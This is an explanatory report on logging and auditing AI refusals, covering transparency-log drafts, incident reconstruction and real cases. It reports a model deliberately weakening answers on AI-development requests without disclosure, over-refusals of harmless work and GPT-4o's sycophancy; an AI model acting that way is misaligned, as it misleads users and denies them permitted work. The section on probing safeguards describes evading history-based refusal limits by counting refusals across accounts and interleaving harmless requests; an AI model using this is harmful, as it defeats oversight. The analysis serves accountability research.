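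The log shows that the provider claimed to have refused, and when, but not whether the refusal was correct. In the example with the bug, a provider that had registered the true total of 0.35 could not later change it to 0.94 without detection, but if the bug had stored 0.94 in the first place, the log would preserve that error.

The design has had little practical testing. Kamimura knows of no external implementations. The organisation behind the draft has published a proof of concept, but nobody has assessed it against the draft's requirements. No regulator, court or auditor has accepted a package of these records as evidence.

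### A refusal without its history

For the worked example, the draft's format would produce eight entries, with an ATTEMPT and a GENERATE for each of the first three requests and an ATTEMPT and a DENY for the fourth. An auditor could confirm that the provider had recorded a refusal of the fourth request, but not that the earlier requests justified it.

The format has no field for the events a refusal relied on. A DENY can include a risk score, but the score must lie between 0 and 1, so the provider could not record the total of 1.352 there. It would presumably record the fourth request's own score of 0.6, which would make the refusal look like a mistake.

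The scores from the first three requests would be missing because the service writes the ATTEMPT before the classifier runs, and the format defines no score for a GENERATE.

An auditor may not even be able to tell which requests belong together. The draft makes the session identifier optional, and it would not connect requests from different sessions anyway. To follow an account-level restriction, the auditor would need the user's pseudonymous identifier, which the draft also makes optional.

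The draft also requires the log to store only a hash of the prompt, not the original text. This keeps harmful or private material out of the log, but nobody can judge from the log whether the second request deserved its score of 0.4. The draft doesn't specify whether "prompt" means the latest message or everything the model read. If a provider hashed only the latest message, two identical requests would have the same prompt hash even if one came at the start of a conversation and the other after twenty suspicious messages.

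### Adding the history: an illustration

The draft lets providers add their own fields, so they could record history without waiting for a new standard. In an illustrative extension, which is not part of any draft, every outcome would have three more fields: a hash of the safety state before the decision, a hash of the safety state after it, and the identifiers of the events the decision relied on.

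In the table, h(0.94) means the hash of a safety state in which the account's total is 0.94. The hashed state also includes the policy version and a secret random number.

| Request | Outcome | State before | State after | Relied-on events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | GENERATE | h(0) | h(0.5) | None |
| R2 | GENERATE | h(0.5) | h(0.8) | R1 |
| R3 | GENERATE | h(0.8) | h(0.94) | R1, R2 |
| R4 | DENY | h(0.94) | h(1.352) | R1, R2, R3 |

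If the user appealed, the provider would give the reviewer the states for R4, including their random numbers. The reviewer would hash them and compare the results with the log to confirm that the provider had not changed the total since registration. The reviewer could also confirm that the total was above the limit and calculate the score from the two totals (1.352 − 0.8 × 0.94 = 0.6).

The state before each decision should match the state after the previous one, so the entries form a chain for each account. This fixes their order regardless of their position in the log. If the provider had left out R2, the break would be visible because the state after R1 would be h(0.5) but the state before R3 would be h(0.8). The same check would help a provider that receives a transcript from a customer, because a missing message would leave a gap in the chain.

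The chain would have to cover the entire safety state, including any restriction already in force. When a language model rereads the conversation, the list of events it relied on would have to include everything it read.

This extension would show that the recorded history led to the refusal under the provider's rule. It would not show that the classifier scored the earlier requests fairly, or rule out a bug that changed the total before the provider registered it. A provider could even invent a suspicious request and add it to the chain at the time, and the chain would still be consistent. Users who received a receipt for each request could compare their receipts with the provider's list, but a missing receipt could mean either that the provider invented the request or that the user lost the receipt.

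### Guessing what a hash conceals

Nobody can reverse a hash directly, but anyone can hash a likely text and see whether the result matches. An ordinary computer can test millions of short prompts a second. Someone with access to the log could hash a list of common questions about drugs, weapons or suicide and find out which ones people had asked. If the entries also contained pseudonymous identifiers, linking one request to a person could reveal that person's other requests under the same identifier.

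Kamimura recommends limiting access to the log, restricting the rate of queries and keeping the data for a limited time. Rate limits don't help against someone who already has a copy of the log, such as a dishonest employee of the transparency service. The draft doesn't suggest adding a long random number to each prompt before hashing it, which would be more effective because the attacker would have to guess the number as well.

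The random number is even more important for the safety state in the illustration, because a computer could try every possible total almost instantly. If no request scores above 1, the total always stays below 5, which leaves only 5,000 possible totals at three decimal places.

A long message is harder to guess but also harder to verify years later, because the person checking it needs exactly the same text, and even one extra space changes the hash. A user who wants to prove what they wrote should keep the original file and any random number the service used. A screenshot or retyped copy might not be enough.

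### Deleting data from an append-only log

Keeping only hashes in the log removes much of the conflict between an append-only log and requests to delete personal data. When a user asks the provider to delete R2, the provider can erase the text and the random number from its own storage and leave the hash in the log. The Merkle tree remains valid, and without the random number, nobody can confirm a guess about the text.

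The provider also loses its ability to prove what R2 contained. A user who has kept the text and the random number can still show that their copy matches the log, so it makes sense for the service to provide the text and number when it issues a receipt. The user could then have the provider's copy deleted and still have the evidence for a later appeal.

The user's identity is a separate problem. Kamimura recommends storing the link between pseudonyms and real people outside the log, with restricted access, and supporting deletion by destroying encryption keys. Once the link is gone, the entries remain but should no longer lead to a name. Times and session identifiers can still reveal patterns, though, and a distinctive pattern might be enough to identify someone. In the illustration, anyone with access to the log could follow one account from state to state.

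Sometimes the provider needs to delete whole entries, for instance when a retention period ends. Crosby and Wallach developed a way to do this that still lets auditors detect improper deletions. Each part of the tree includes a summary of the entries below it, such as whether any of them must be kept. The provider can then discard the entries in a branch but keep the branch's hash and summary. Auditors can no longer read those entries, but they can check that the agreed rule didn't protect any of them. This check works only if the provider labelled the entries correctly at the start.

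### Can hardware prove that every request was logged?

If a service never records a request, nobody can recover it from the log later. The refusal draft mentions trusted hardware as one possible remedy. A special chip measures the software running on a computer and signs the result, a process called attestation. An outsider can then check whether the measurement matches that of a published program that always writes an ATTEMPT before the safety check.

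Kamimura cautions that attestation alone doesn't show that every request was logged. A provider could run the approved program on one computer and send some requests to another that has no such chip. The user's software could reduce this risk by connecting only to computers with a valid attestation, but most people use AI through a website or app that the provider controls.

Crosby and Wallach also warn that the security of such systems depends on the hardware withstanding even an attacker with complete physical access. An AI provider often has that access because the computers are in its own data centre. Crosby and Wallach's auditing method doesn't rely on special chips, but it covers only events already added to the log. The two approaches therefore address different weaknesses, and a provider that wanted to convince sceptical outsiders would probably need both.

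### Related drafts

Two other individual drafts address related problems. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, proposes a log for important actions by AI agents, such as payments and credit decisions. The April 2026 revision has expired. In the proposal, each agent has its own hash chain with consecutive sequence numbers, so deleting a pair of entries would leave a gap in the numbering. Emirdag also requires an independent custodian for the log, and says the guarantees are void if the same organisation operates the agent and holds the evidence.

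Emirdag includes an optional field that links a record to an earlier one, which is closer to a relied-on event than anything in the refusal draft. But the field can link to only one earlier record, and the refusal in the worked example depended on three. The format also has no outcome for a refusal. The closest is "failed", which could equally describe a payment that didn't go through.

Sabey (2026), in *Refusal Transparency*, records tests instead of customers' requests. The operator of a system that governs AI agents runs a published set of attacks against it and signs a report of which ones the system refused. Each report contains a value that determines details of the test, such as the identifiers used, so the operator cannot present an old run as a new one. However, the operator tests its own system, and outsiders have to take its word that customers use the same version.

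Each of Sabey's tests runs on a fresh, isolated copy of the system, so earlier tests can't affect the result. To test a history-dependent refusal, the operator would have to build the history into the test. For the worked example, it could send all four requests from a new account and publish the running total after each one. Outsiders could then check that the total works as the provider describes, but a customer would still need the record of their own account.

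## Reconstructing an incident from the logs

Once investigators have the records for an account, they can try to reconstruct why the service refused a request. They need to preserve the evidence, build a timeline, recover the safety state at each step, replay the decisions, test other possible causes and report what remains unknown. The same steps apply when the complaint is that a service answered someone it should have refused.

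Two published frameworks cover most of this sequence, although neither focuses on refusals. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the possible causes of an incident into three types and list the records needed to tell them apart. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, explain how an investigation depends on what the investigator can access. Nobody has yet tested their workflow on a range of real investigations.

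### Preserving the evidence

Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds of evidence by how quickly they disappear. The contents of the processor's memory go first, often within a single request. The full text that the model read goes next and is usually lost unless the service logged it. The model's weights and training data last longest. Investigators should start by collecting the evidence within their reach that will disappear soonest.

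The running total in the worked example belongs near the top of that list, because every new request overwrites it. Someone who looked at the account after two more harmless questions would find no restriction. The investigator therefore first copies the safety state, recording its hash and the time, and then suspends automatic deletion of the account's logs.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when an incident needs investigating. They accept that a thorough investigation may be impossible under zero data retention. Even long retention periods can be too short, because they start when the log is created and people may discover the harm much later. The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but about eight months passed between OpenAI's ban on the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account and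 the attack.

The first people affected by an incident usually have the least evidence about it. A user who gets a refusal may have only a screenshot, while the provider has the scores, the rules and the model.

### Building the timeline

A timeline puts requests, scores, notices, rule changes and human reviews in order. It should also show who or what produced each message, which can be hard to determine. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, a 2026 forensic study of the personal AI assistant OpenClaw, describes how the assistant can hand tasks to a second agent. The second agent's transcript labels its instructions as coming from the "user", although the assistant wrote them. If a classifier flagged one of those instructions, the flag could count against a person who had never seen it.

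Other records can reveal the true origin, but some don't last long. OpenClaw's list of these second agents may drop an entry after 60 minutes, although the transcript often survives. The study suggests sorting an agent's actions into those the user directly requested, those the agent inferred from an ambiguous instruction, those it started itself, and those whose origin nobody can determine.

The evidence may also be spread across several companies. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), someone forwards an agent's output to a ticketing system, which strips out the record of how the agent produced it. The paper's experiments show that investigators can still recover some of the actions and work out who was responsible. A shared identifier makes this much easier. In the Cursor case, the request ID connected a misleading error message at one company to an account restriction at another.

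### Recovering a missing safety state

Investigators can sometimes calculate a missing score from the records around it. Suppose the record of the second request in the worked example is missing, but the neighbouring records show a total of 0.5 after the first request and 0.8 before the third. If only one request is missing, its score must have been 0.4 (0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5).

If two requests are missing, the investigator can no longer work out their individual scores from the totals. Scores of 0.1 and 0.4 would take the total from 0.5 to 0.8, but so would scores of 0.5 and 0.08. If the surrounding records are correct, the investigator could confirm the total but couldn't tell which missing request was riskier, which matters if the user disputes one of them.

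It also helps to find out what the service did with each score. A log may contain hundreds of flags that no part of the system ever read. These flags are evidence of what the provider could have known, but they are not safety state and cannot have caused a refusal.

### Conversation history supplied by a client

API customers often resend the earlier conversation with each request, so they may have the most convenient copy. The customer could have added or removed messages, so this copy is weak evidence unless the server also logged the conversation. The OpenClaw study describes comparing the transcript with the log, since an action that appears only in the log may mean someone edited the transcript.

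A matching server log shows which messages the model received, but not that the user typed the earlier ones or that the model wrote the replies attributed to it. The final request in a twenty-message conversation contains all the earlier messages as the client sent them, and the client's software could have fabricated messages from either side. Investigators should look for a separate log entry for each earlier request and check that the logged replies match those in the final request.

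If a bug inserted another customer's messages into the history, those messages may well have caused the refusal, but they are not evidence that the user who was refused did anything wrong.

### Replaying the decision and testing other causes

If the original versions and inputs survive, investigators can replay the decision. If a language model made it, they should replay it several times and report how often it leads to a refusal, because the result can vary. In the OpenClaw tests, the same request for a reminder sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file, even though the researchers had fixed every condition they could control.

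A but-for test on the earlier messages can show that history mattered, but other causes may have contributed. Ezell and colleagues distinguish system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. By cognitive errors they mean visible failures in how an agent handles information, and they don't assume that it thinks like a person. Applied to a refusal, the three types might look like this:

| Type of cause | Possible example | How to test it |
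|---|---|---|
| System factor | A classifier update made the scores higher | Score the same text with the old and new versions |
| Contextual factor | A web page the agent opened contained alarming text | Replay the request without the page |
| Cognitive error | The model mistook a film script for a real plan | Replay the request with the fiction clearly labelled |

These causes can combine. After GPT-4o became too sycophantic in 2025, OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem together. Testing each change separately could have missed this, just as testing each earlier request separately could miss a combined effect in the worked example.

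Dehghantanha and Homayoun also tell investigators to consider the possibility that nobody attacked the system and nothing malfunctioned. For a refusal, this would mean the classifier, the formula and the limit all worked as designed, but the design was too strict for this user.

### Reporting what remains unknown

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate their approach with a fictional financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that trained the model can trace the behaviour with high confidence to poisoned training examples. The firm that uses the assistant has logs but not the model, so it reaches a conclusion with medium confidence. A regulator who sees only the outputs can show that the behaviour was harmful but cannot tell which of the possible causes was responsible, partly because the provider has since updated the model. The final report gives a confidence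 level for each claim.

The provider has the most evidence about an incident but often has the most to lose, so its greater access doesn't always make its conclusions more trustworthy. Outsiders have more reason to trust the provider's records if they come from a tamper-evident log.

For the worked example, a careful report might say that the running total certainly caused the refusal and that no single earlier request was necessary for it. The report should also list any scores that nobody can check because the provider has deleted the scored text. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends that reports on AI agents also document the agent's memory, the origin of any outside data and how independently the agent acted. These details would help show whether the user was responsible for a flagged request.

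### Grok: counting failures without counting refusals

In January 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent. xAI limited image generation to paying users on 9 January, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days. Kamimura writes that Grok generated millions of harmful images while xAI claimed that its moderation was working, and that outsiders could not verify whether refusals had occurred. Kamimura is proposing a log format to solve this problem, so the account isn't an independent finding.

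The difficulty it describes is real, though, because people could see and save the harmful images that users posted, but refusals left no public trace. Suppose outsiders had found 10,000 harmful images. The safeguards might have blocked 99% of a million requests, or none of 10,000. The images would show 10,000 failures in either case, so outsiders would need a record of the refusals to know how often the safeguards had worked.

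Testing Grok after 9 January would not have settled the question. By then, a free account could no longer generate images, whatever the request. A new paid account would have had no history, so testing with one could not show whether Grok restricted people who had repeatedly asked for harmful images. To check a claim like that, investigators would need records of the attempts, outcomes and safety state for the accounts involved.

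### Tumbler Ridge: a ban that didn't follow the person

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students at the local secondary school. In June 2025, OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT account linked to the shooter. The Wall Street Journal reported that an automated system had flagged conversations describing gun violence over several days, and that about a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police. OpenAI decided that the activity didn't meet its criteria for a police referral.

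Victims' families and the provincial government have since sued OpenAI. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports a total of 37 claims. Complaints filed on 2 September allege that OpenAI knew about the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

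Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting, says the province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province bases this allegation on what whistleblowers told the Wall Street Journal. Internal messages from June 2025 would be better evidence, because the people involved wrote them before they knew about the attack.

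Evidence about the chats themselves has improved. In September, the magazine Mother Jones published a detailed account of them, but *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (The Canadian Press, 2026) noted that the magazine did not disclose its sources. According to *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026), a US federal judge ordered the release of the chats on 3 December, finding that OpenAI had not given specific, compelling reasons for secrecy. Tactical advice and instructions for making weapons will stay sealed. *Here's what to know about revelations in latest Tumbler Ridge court documents* (Owen, 2026) reports that the court documents include advice ChatGPT gave the shooter on the day of the attack.

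The shooter still had access to ChatGPT after the ban because a second account stayed active, as the lawyer Kyla Lee notes in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (2026). As in the worked example, the old account's safety state may not carry over to a new one. Investigators should therefore ask whether OpenAI's systems flagged the second account before the attack, and whether those systems had enough information to link it to the first.

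In its April 2026 statement on community safety, OpenAI says it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. Its criteria allow for users who never state the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The statement doesn't mention Tumbler Ridge or give the earlier criteria, so it's unclear whether OpenAI would now report the June 2025 conversations.

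It is also unclear whether a report would have prevented the attack. The police had already visited the home over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which they later returned to their owner. A warning from OpenAI might have changed how they saw the case, but a replay can't show what they would have done.

### Raine v. OpenAI: what a count of flags can prove

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August in San Francisco Superior Court. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. It also alleges that flagged messages rose from two or three a week to more than 20 a week, while ChatGPT continued the conversations.

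OpenAI denies responsibility and said in its November 2025 response that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides rely on counts, but neither count shows whether ChatGPT responded well at the moments that mattered most. To find out, an investigator would need to compare each flag with the reply that followed it.

If the scores were accurate probabilities, at most about two of the 23 highest-scoring flags would be false alarms, along with between 16 and 79 of the 158 flags scored between 50% and 90%. Even a correct flag shows only that a message concerned self-harm, and that message could be a question for a school essay. A rising weekly count is more worrying than an isolated flag, but heavier use could explain part of the increase, so investigators would also need the total number of messages.

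The most important question may be whether any part of ChatGPT read the earlier flags when determining how to respond. If none did, the service processed the later messages without using the warnings it had already recorded, which would mean that OpenAI had a warning history but no safety state.

Other families have cited simpler counts. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, a father says that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's ChatGPT sessions. A word count is easier to check than a classifier's flags because it requires only the transcript, not the classifier. But it is even weaker evidence of risk, and this one doesn't separate the son's words from ChatGPT's.

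The father's case is one of 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED reported on 1 December 2026 that the families were still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. No court appears to have made findings on the flag counts in the Raine complaint, so they remain allegations.

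### Two opposite failures, and the problem of hindsight

Accumulated records can reveal two opposite failures. A service may act on a history that doesn't justify the action, as ChatGPT did when it refused to draw a coffee cup. Or a company may do too little about a history that contains serious warnings, as the Raine and Tumbler Ridge lawsuits allege. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge account, so the dispute there is about whether a ban was enough.

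A stricter system misses fewer harmful requests but refuses more legitimate ones. If the limit in the worked example had been 0.9 instead of 1, the service would have refused the third request, which scored only 0.3. That refusal would look wise if the user turned out to be planning an attack and absurd if the user was a nurse, even though the record would be the same.

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once we know an outcome, to see it as more predictable than it was. It makes a history of flags especially misleading, because investigators usually read the histories that ended badly. Suppose a service bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of those users later attack someone. An investigator who reads those five histories will find warnings in every one. But the staff who reviewed the accounts saw all 10,000 histories, of which only 1 in 2,000 led to an attack. Reporting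 them all would have sent the police 9,995 reports about people who never attacked anyone.

These numbers are invented, and a company can't use them to excuse every failure to act. Some histories are much more alarming than others, and a company can take steps short of calling the police, such as having a specialist review the case. A fair investigation would give reviewers only the information available at the time and mix the case with similar ones that ended harmlessly. If the reviewers still flag that history as urgent without knowing the outcome, the argument that the company should have acted is much stronger.

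The same method works for a disputed refusal. Reviewers who already know the user is a nurse may find the earlier flags ridiculous, even if the service could not have known the user's job.

### How quickly companies must report

Incident-reporting laws give some investigations a deadline. The main rules in California, New York and the EU are:

| Rule | Deadline | Would a wrongful refusal count? |
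|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No, unless it was part of a critical safety incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Very unlikely |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | 15 days for most serious incidents; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Only if it led to serious harm or broke laws protecting fundamental rights |

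SB 53 covers events such as the theft of a model's weights that leads to injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A faulty classifier could wrongly lock thousands of people out of their accounts without coming close to either threshold. The Tumbler Ridge attack also fell below the casualty threshold.

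The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader because it includes indirect harm. Suppose a hospital's AI system refused a nurse's urgent question because of old flags, and a patient suffered serious harm as a result. The incident could be reportable if the system counted as high-risk. The investigation would have to show a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and the provider might argue that the nurse could have found the answer elsewhere. An amendment has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

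Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have separate EU reporting duties. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft of the code of practice for these models, under which providers would report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and analyze the root cause. Most wrongful refusals would never be reported this way because the harm is too small or too hard to trace.

For incidents that qualify, 72 hours should be enough to preserve the evidence and draft a timeline, but probably not to replay every decision and rule out other causes. An early report therefore needs to separate what investigators have established from the logs from what they still have to test. Companies should secure the logs before the final analysis, because the logs may be deleted before the report is due. If a company keeps logs for 30 days, discovers an incident 20 days after the request and has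 15 days to report it, the logs will be gone five days before the deadline.

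## What users are told

Investigators may need weeks to reconstruct a refusal, but the user sees a notice within seconds and usually has only a sentence or two to go on. Suppose that the four requests in the worked example all concerned cybersecurity. After refusing the fourth, the service could show any of these notices:

| What the notice discloses | Wording |
|---|---|
| Only the refusal | "We can't complete this request." |
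| Policy category | "We can't complete this request because of our cybersecurity policy." |
| Scope and duration | "Because of recent activity, we have restricted your whole account. The restriction usually ends within two or three low-risk requests." |
| Relied-on events | "We refused this request because of its content and your requests at 13:20, 13:35 and 13:50. Any two of those three would have been enough." |
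| Full rule and threshold | "Your requests scored 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6. Each time, we keep 80% of your old total and add the new score. We refuse at 1 or above, and your total is 1.352." |

### What the user could do next

Most people who are told only that their request was refused would probably try again. In this example, the service counts the retry as another risky request. The total rises to 1.68, and the service then refuses the next two harmless requests instead of one.

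A user who learns the category will probably rewrite the request. Suppose they send three toned-down versions that each score 0.1. The totals are 1.18, 1.05 and 0.94, so the service refuses the first two and answers the third. The user would naturally conclude that the third wording was the acceptable one, although the service answered it because the total had fallen.

Knowing the scope and duration would prevent both mistakes. The user would also know that neither a new chat nor waiting will help, since this total falls only when they send something. "Try again later" would be bad advice here, although it would be right for a restriction that expires after seven days. The user can ask a few routine questions and carry on working, but they can't dispute the restriction in any detail because they don't know which requests led to it.

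A list of the events the refusal was based on lets the user check whether they sent those requests, which matters if someone has stolen their password. They can also explain what the requests were for. Without the last sentence of that notice, the user might focus on the request that was easiest to explain, but correcting just one of the three scores would not lift the refusal.

A notice that gives the full rule lets the user check the arithmetic and catch a bug such as a wrongly stored total. Most people wouldn't want to, and the numbers could make the decision look more objective than it is, because the user still can't see why the second request scored 0.4. This notice would also be the most useful to someone trying to get around the rule.

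### Where real notices fall

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly disclose a category or less:

| What the notice discloses | Closest real example |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even the refusal | Claude Fable 5's original limits on AI development requests |
| Only the refusal | OpenAI's "This content can't be shown" |
| Policy category | The Claude API's "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm" |
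| Category and a hint of history | OpenAI's "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk" |
| Scope | OpenAI's "identifier blocked" error |
| Relied-on events | OpenAI's findings about a paused agent |
| Full rule and threshold | No known example |

When a classifier refuses a request, Anthropic's API normally returns one of five policy areas and a short explanation, but it leaves both fields empty if the refusal doesn't fit a named area. The wording of the explanation can vary. An example from AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, includes the phrase "restrictions on violative cyber content". Neither this example nor Anthropic's own mentions an earlier turn in the conversation.

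In the API, a "request" includes the whole conversation that the developer resends, so Anthropic's sentence can be accurate even when an old message caused the refusal. Someone who saw the sentence in an app would almost certainly think it referred to their latest message.

Anthropic's example response doesn't identify the turn developers need to remove or rephrase, so they have to find it by trial and error or clear the whole conversation. Anthropic also advises developers to write their own user-friendly messages, so the end user may learn even less than the developer.

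A switch to a weaker model is easier to notice at first than later on. Anthropic says the Claude apps show a notice when the model changes and label the answer with the model that wrote it. In the API, a marker shows where one model took over from another, but later turns under sticky routing show the switch only in the model's name and the usage data.

OpenAI's "multiple flags" notice is the only one in the table that mentions the user's history. The plural "conversations" suggests that the problem extends beyond the current chat, but the notice omits the number of flags and how long they count. OpenAI's June 2026 help page described this as older wording that some models and app versions might still use. The newer wording began "This request requires additional safety checks". The page explained that recent account activity could also trigger these checks, but a user who saw only the newer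 notice would have had no reason to suspect their history.

The page partly filled that gap by explaining the account-level checks, and it warned that clicking the thumbs-down button would not immediately remove them. In July, OpenAI removed both that explanation and the quoted notices, and the new version gave no reason for the change. The page still advises users to narrow the request and to contact support if a clearly harmless one is repeatedly blocked. That advice suits a refusal caused by the current request, but it doesn't help someone with a flagged account understand why their requests are being refused.

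For other restrictions, OpenAI discloses more in its documentation than in the error message. A person who sees only the "cyber_policy" code doesn't learn the restriction's scope or the seven-day period that OpenAI describes to developers. The "identifier blocked" error does make the scope clear. OpenAI's *Safety*, a technical reference for developers, describes a notice that includes the affected identifier and indicates whether the notice is a warning or a deactivation, but its reason field can be empty.

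OpenAI gives its fullest explanations when it suspects that one of its own agents has misread the user's instructions. It advises users to compare the findings about a paused agent with what the agent did, and its alerts to developers include the ID of the request concerned. This information is close to a list of the events the decision relied on, so notices this detailed are feasible, at least when OpenAI suspects the software rather than the user.

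In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that the reply to an appeal did not identify the prompt that had triggered an account warning, the relevant part of the policy or what to avoid in future. The developer was building ordinary business software, with features such as logins and backups, and no longer knew how to continue safely. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, another user reported that the deactivation notice contained no appeal form, only a generic suggestion to contact the help centre. The user guessed that some administrative commands were to blame and posted the case number and organisation ID publicly, hoping an employee would see them. Both posts give only the user's side, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for its decisions.

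### Hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

A provider can also limit an answer without telling the user. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company disclosed the practice in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety. If a request concerned cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, Fable would give a deliberately weakened answer with no sign that anything was missing. Requests about cybersecurity and biology also got a less capable response, from a weaker model, but the user saw a notice.

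Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The limits depended on the subject of the request, not on the user's history, but they raised the same question of what users should know. Anthropic had published the rule but didn't tell users when it affected an answer. A researcher who got a poor answer about training a model couldn't tell whether the cause was an ordinary mistake by Fable or the limits, so researchers had reason to doubt even the answers that the limits hadn't affected.

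The backlash began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, called losing access in an underhand way "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, described the policy as "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else. A visible notice would address the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's.

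By the next day, Anthropic had reversed the policy and apologised, telling Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Users would now be able to see when a flagged request went to Claude Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely. But in November 2026, Anthropic's API documentation still listed AI development as one of its five policy areas and warned that harmless machine learning work could trigger it.

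### Can attackers learn from a notice?

Anthropic had hidden the limits for security, saying in the statement Willison quotes that "visible safeguards can be probed". An attacker who can see each refusal can keep changing a request until one version gets through. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. After the reversal, it warned that users might see more false positives.

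That drawback may have proved manageable. By September 2026, Anthropic counted AI development among the areas where its false positive rates were lowest. But it hasn't published those rates or estimated how many determined users get through, so it is hard to know whether the visible version works as well as the hidden one would have.

Probing works even when the notice contains no explanation. Suppose an attacker opens several new accounts with the service in the worked example and uses each to send one wording of a request repeatedly. A wording that scores 0.5 is refused on the third attempt, one that scores 0.3 is refused on the fifth, and one that scores 0.2 is never refused. By counting attempts, the attacker can rank the wordings by risk without learning anything about the formula. Vague notices would do little to prevent this, and they would leave honest users without an explanation.

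The full rule would help an attacker considerably more. An attacker who knew it could work out that sending four harmless requests between risky ones scoring 0.6 keeps the total below 0.9 indefinitely. With only three harmless requests between them, the service would refuse the fifth risky one. The individual scores may be even more useful to an attacker than the formula, because they show immediately whether the classifier rates a new wording as less risky.

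A list of the events behind a refusal falls somewhere in between. Users already have the text of their own messages, but the list shows which ones contributed to the refusal. If the service counted only high-risk requests, someone who had split a harmful project into 20 parts would learn exactly which parts to disguise. In the worked example, every earlier request counted, so the list would reveal less.

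Providers can also make probing expensive instead of hiding the safeguard. To disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, Anthropic charges customers for refusals in three categories, including biology and AI development, even if the model hasn't produced any output. A customer with a legitimate request can therefore pay for a mistaken refusal, which is presumably why Anthropic limits the charges to categories where mistakes are rare.

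*Know Why Your Access Was Denied* (Kapadia, Sampemane and Campbell, 2004) addressed a similar problem in systems that control access to resources. Permission could depend on circumstances such as the time of day or the temperature, so access that worked in the morning might fail in the afternoon for no obvious reason. Users needed useful feedback, but giving it indiscriminately could expose a confidential security policy.

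A system called Know represents the access policy as a binary decision diagram, which breaks it down into yes-or-no questions. Know advises users on how to gain access, and cost functions help it choose which way to suggest. A separate set of rules, the meta-policy, determines which parts of the access policy this advice may disclose.

For the worked example, a provider could write a meta-policy under which every user could learn the scope of the restriction and roughly how it ends. Users who had verified their identity could also see the events the provider relied on, and only an auditor would see the scores and the formula. One of OpenAI's notices already works a little like this. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a user quotes a message that attributes the refusal to OpenAI's caution about biological research and invites eligible researchers to apply for Trusted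 Access, its programme for approved users. The message gives researchers a next step without disclosing the rule, although the user thought the programme was available only in the United States.

OpenAI may require people who want access to its less restricted cybersecurity tools to verify their identity. It warns that its support staff cannot provide details about the checks behind a failed verification. An honest applicant who failed because of a technical problem would therefore get the same answer as a criminal who submitted a forged document.

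*Know* is a better model for the running total than for the classifier scores behind it. A rule such as "refuse when the total reaches 1" has a clear condition, but a classifier doesn't score a message by working through a list of conditions that the system could selectively disclose. Limiting what each notice reveals also doesn't stop an attacker from collecting notices from many accounts. Even so, security seems a weak reason to withhold the scope of a restriction. An attacker can discover the scope by opening a new chat, while an honest user may waste hours rewriting a request that didn't cause the refusal.

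### What user studies have found

Researchers have tested how people react to explained and unexplained refusals, though not to refusals based on history. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people in the United States each rate 18 prewritten responses to factual questions. Most groups saw either two or four refusals. Some of these groups were also told that the AI had refused because it found conflicting information or too little relevant information.

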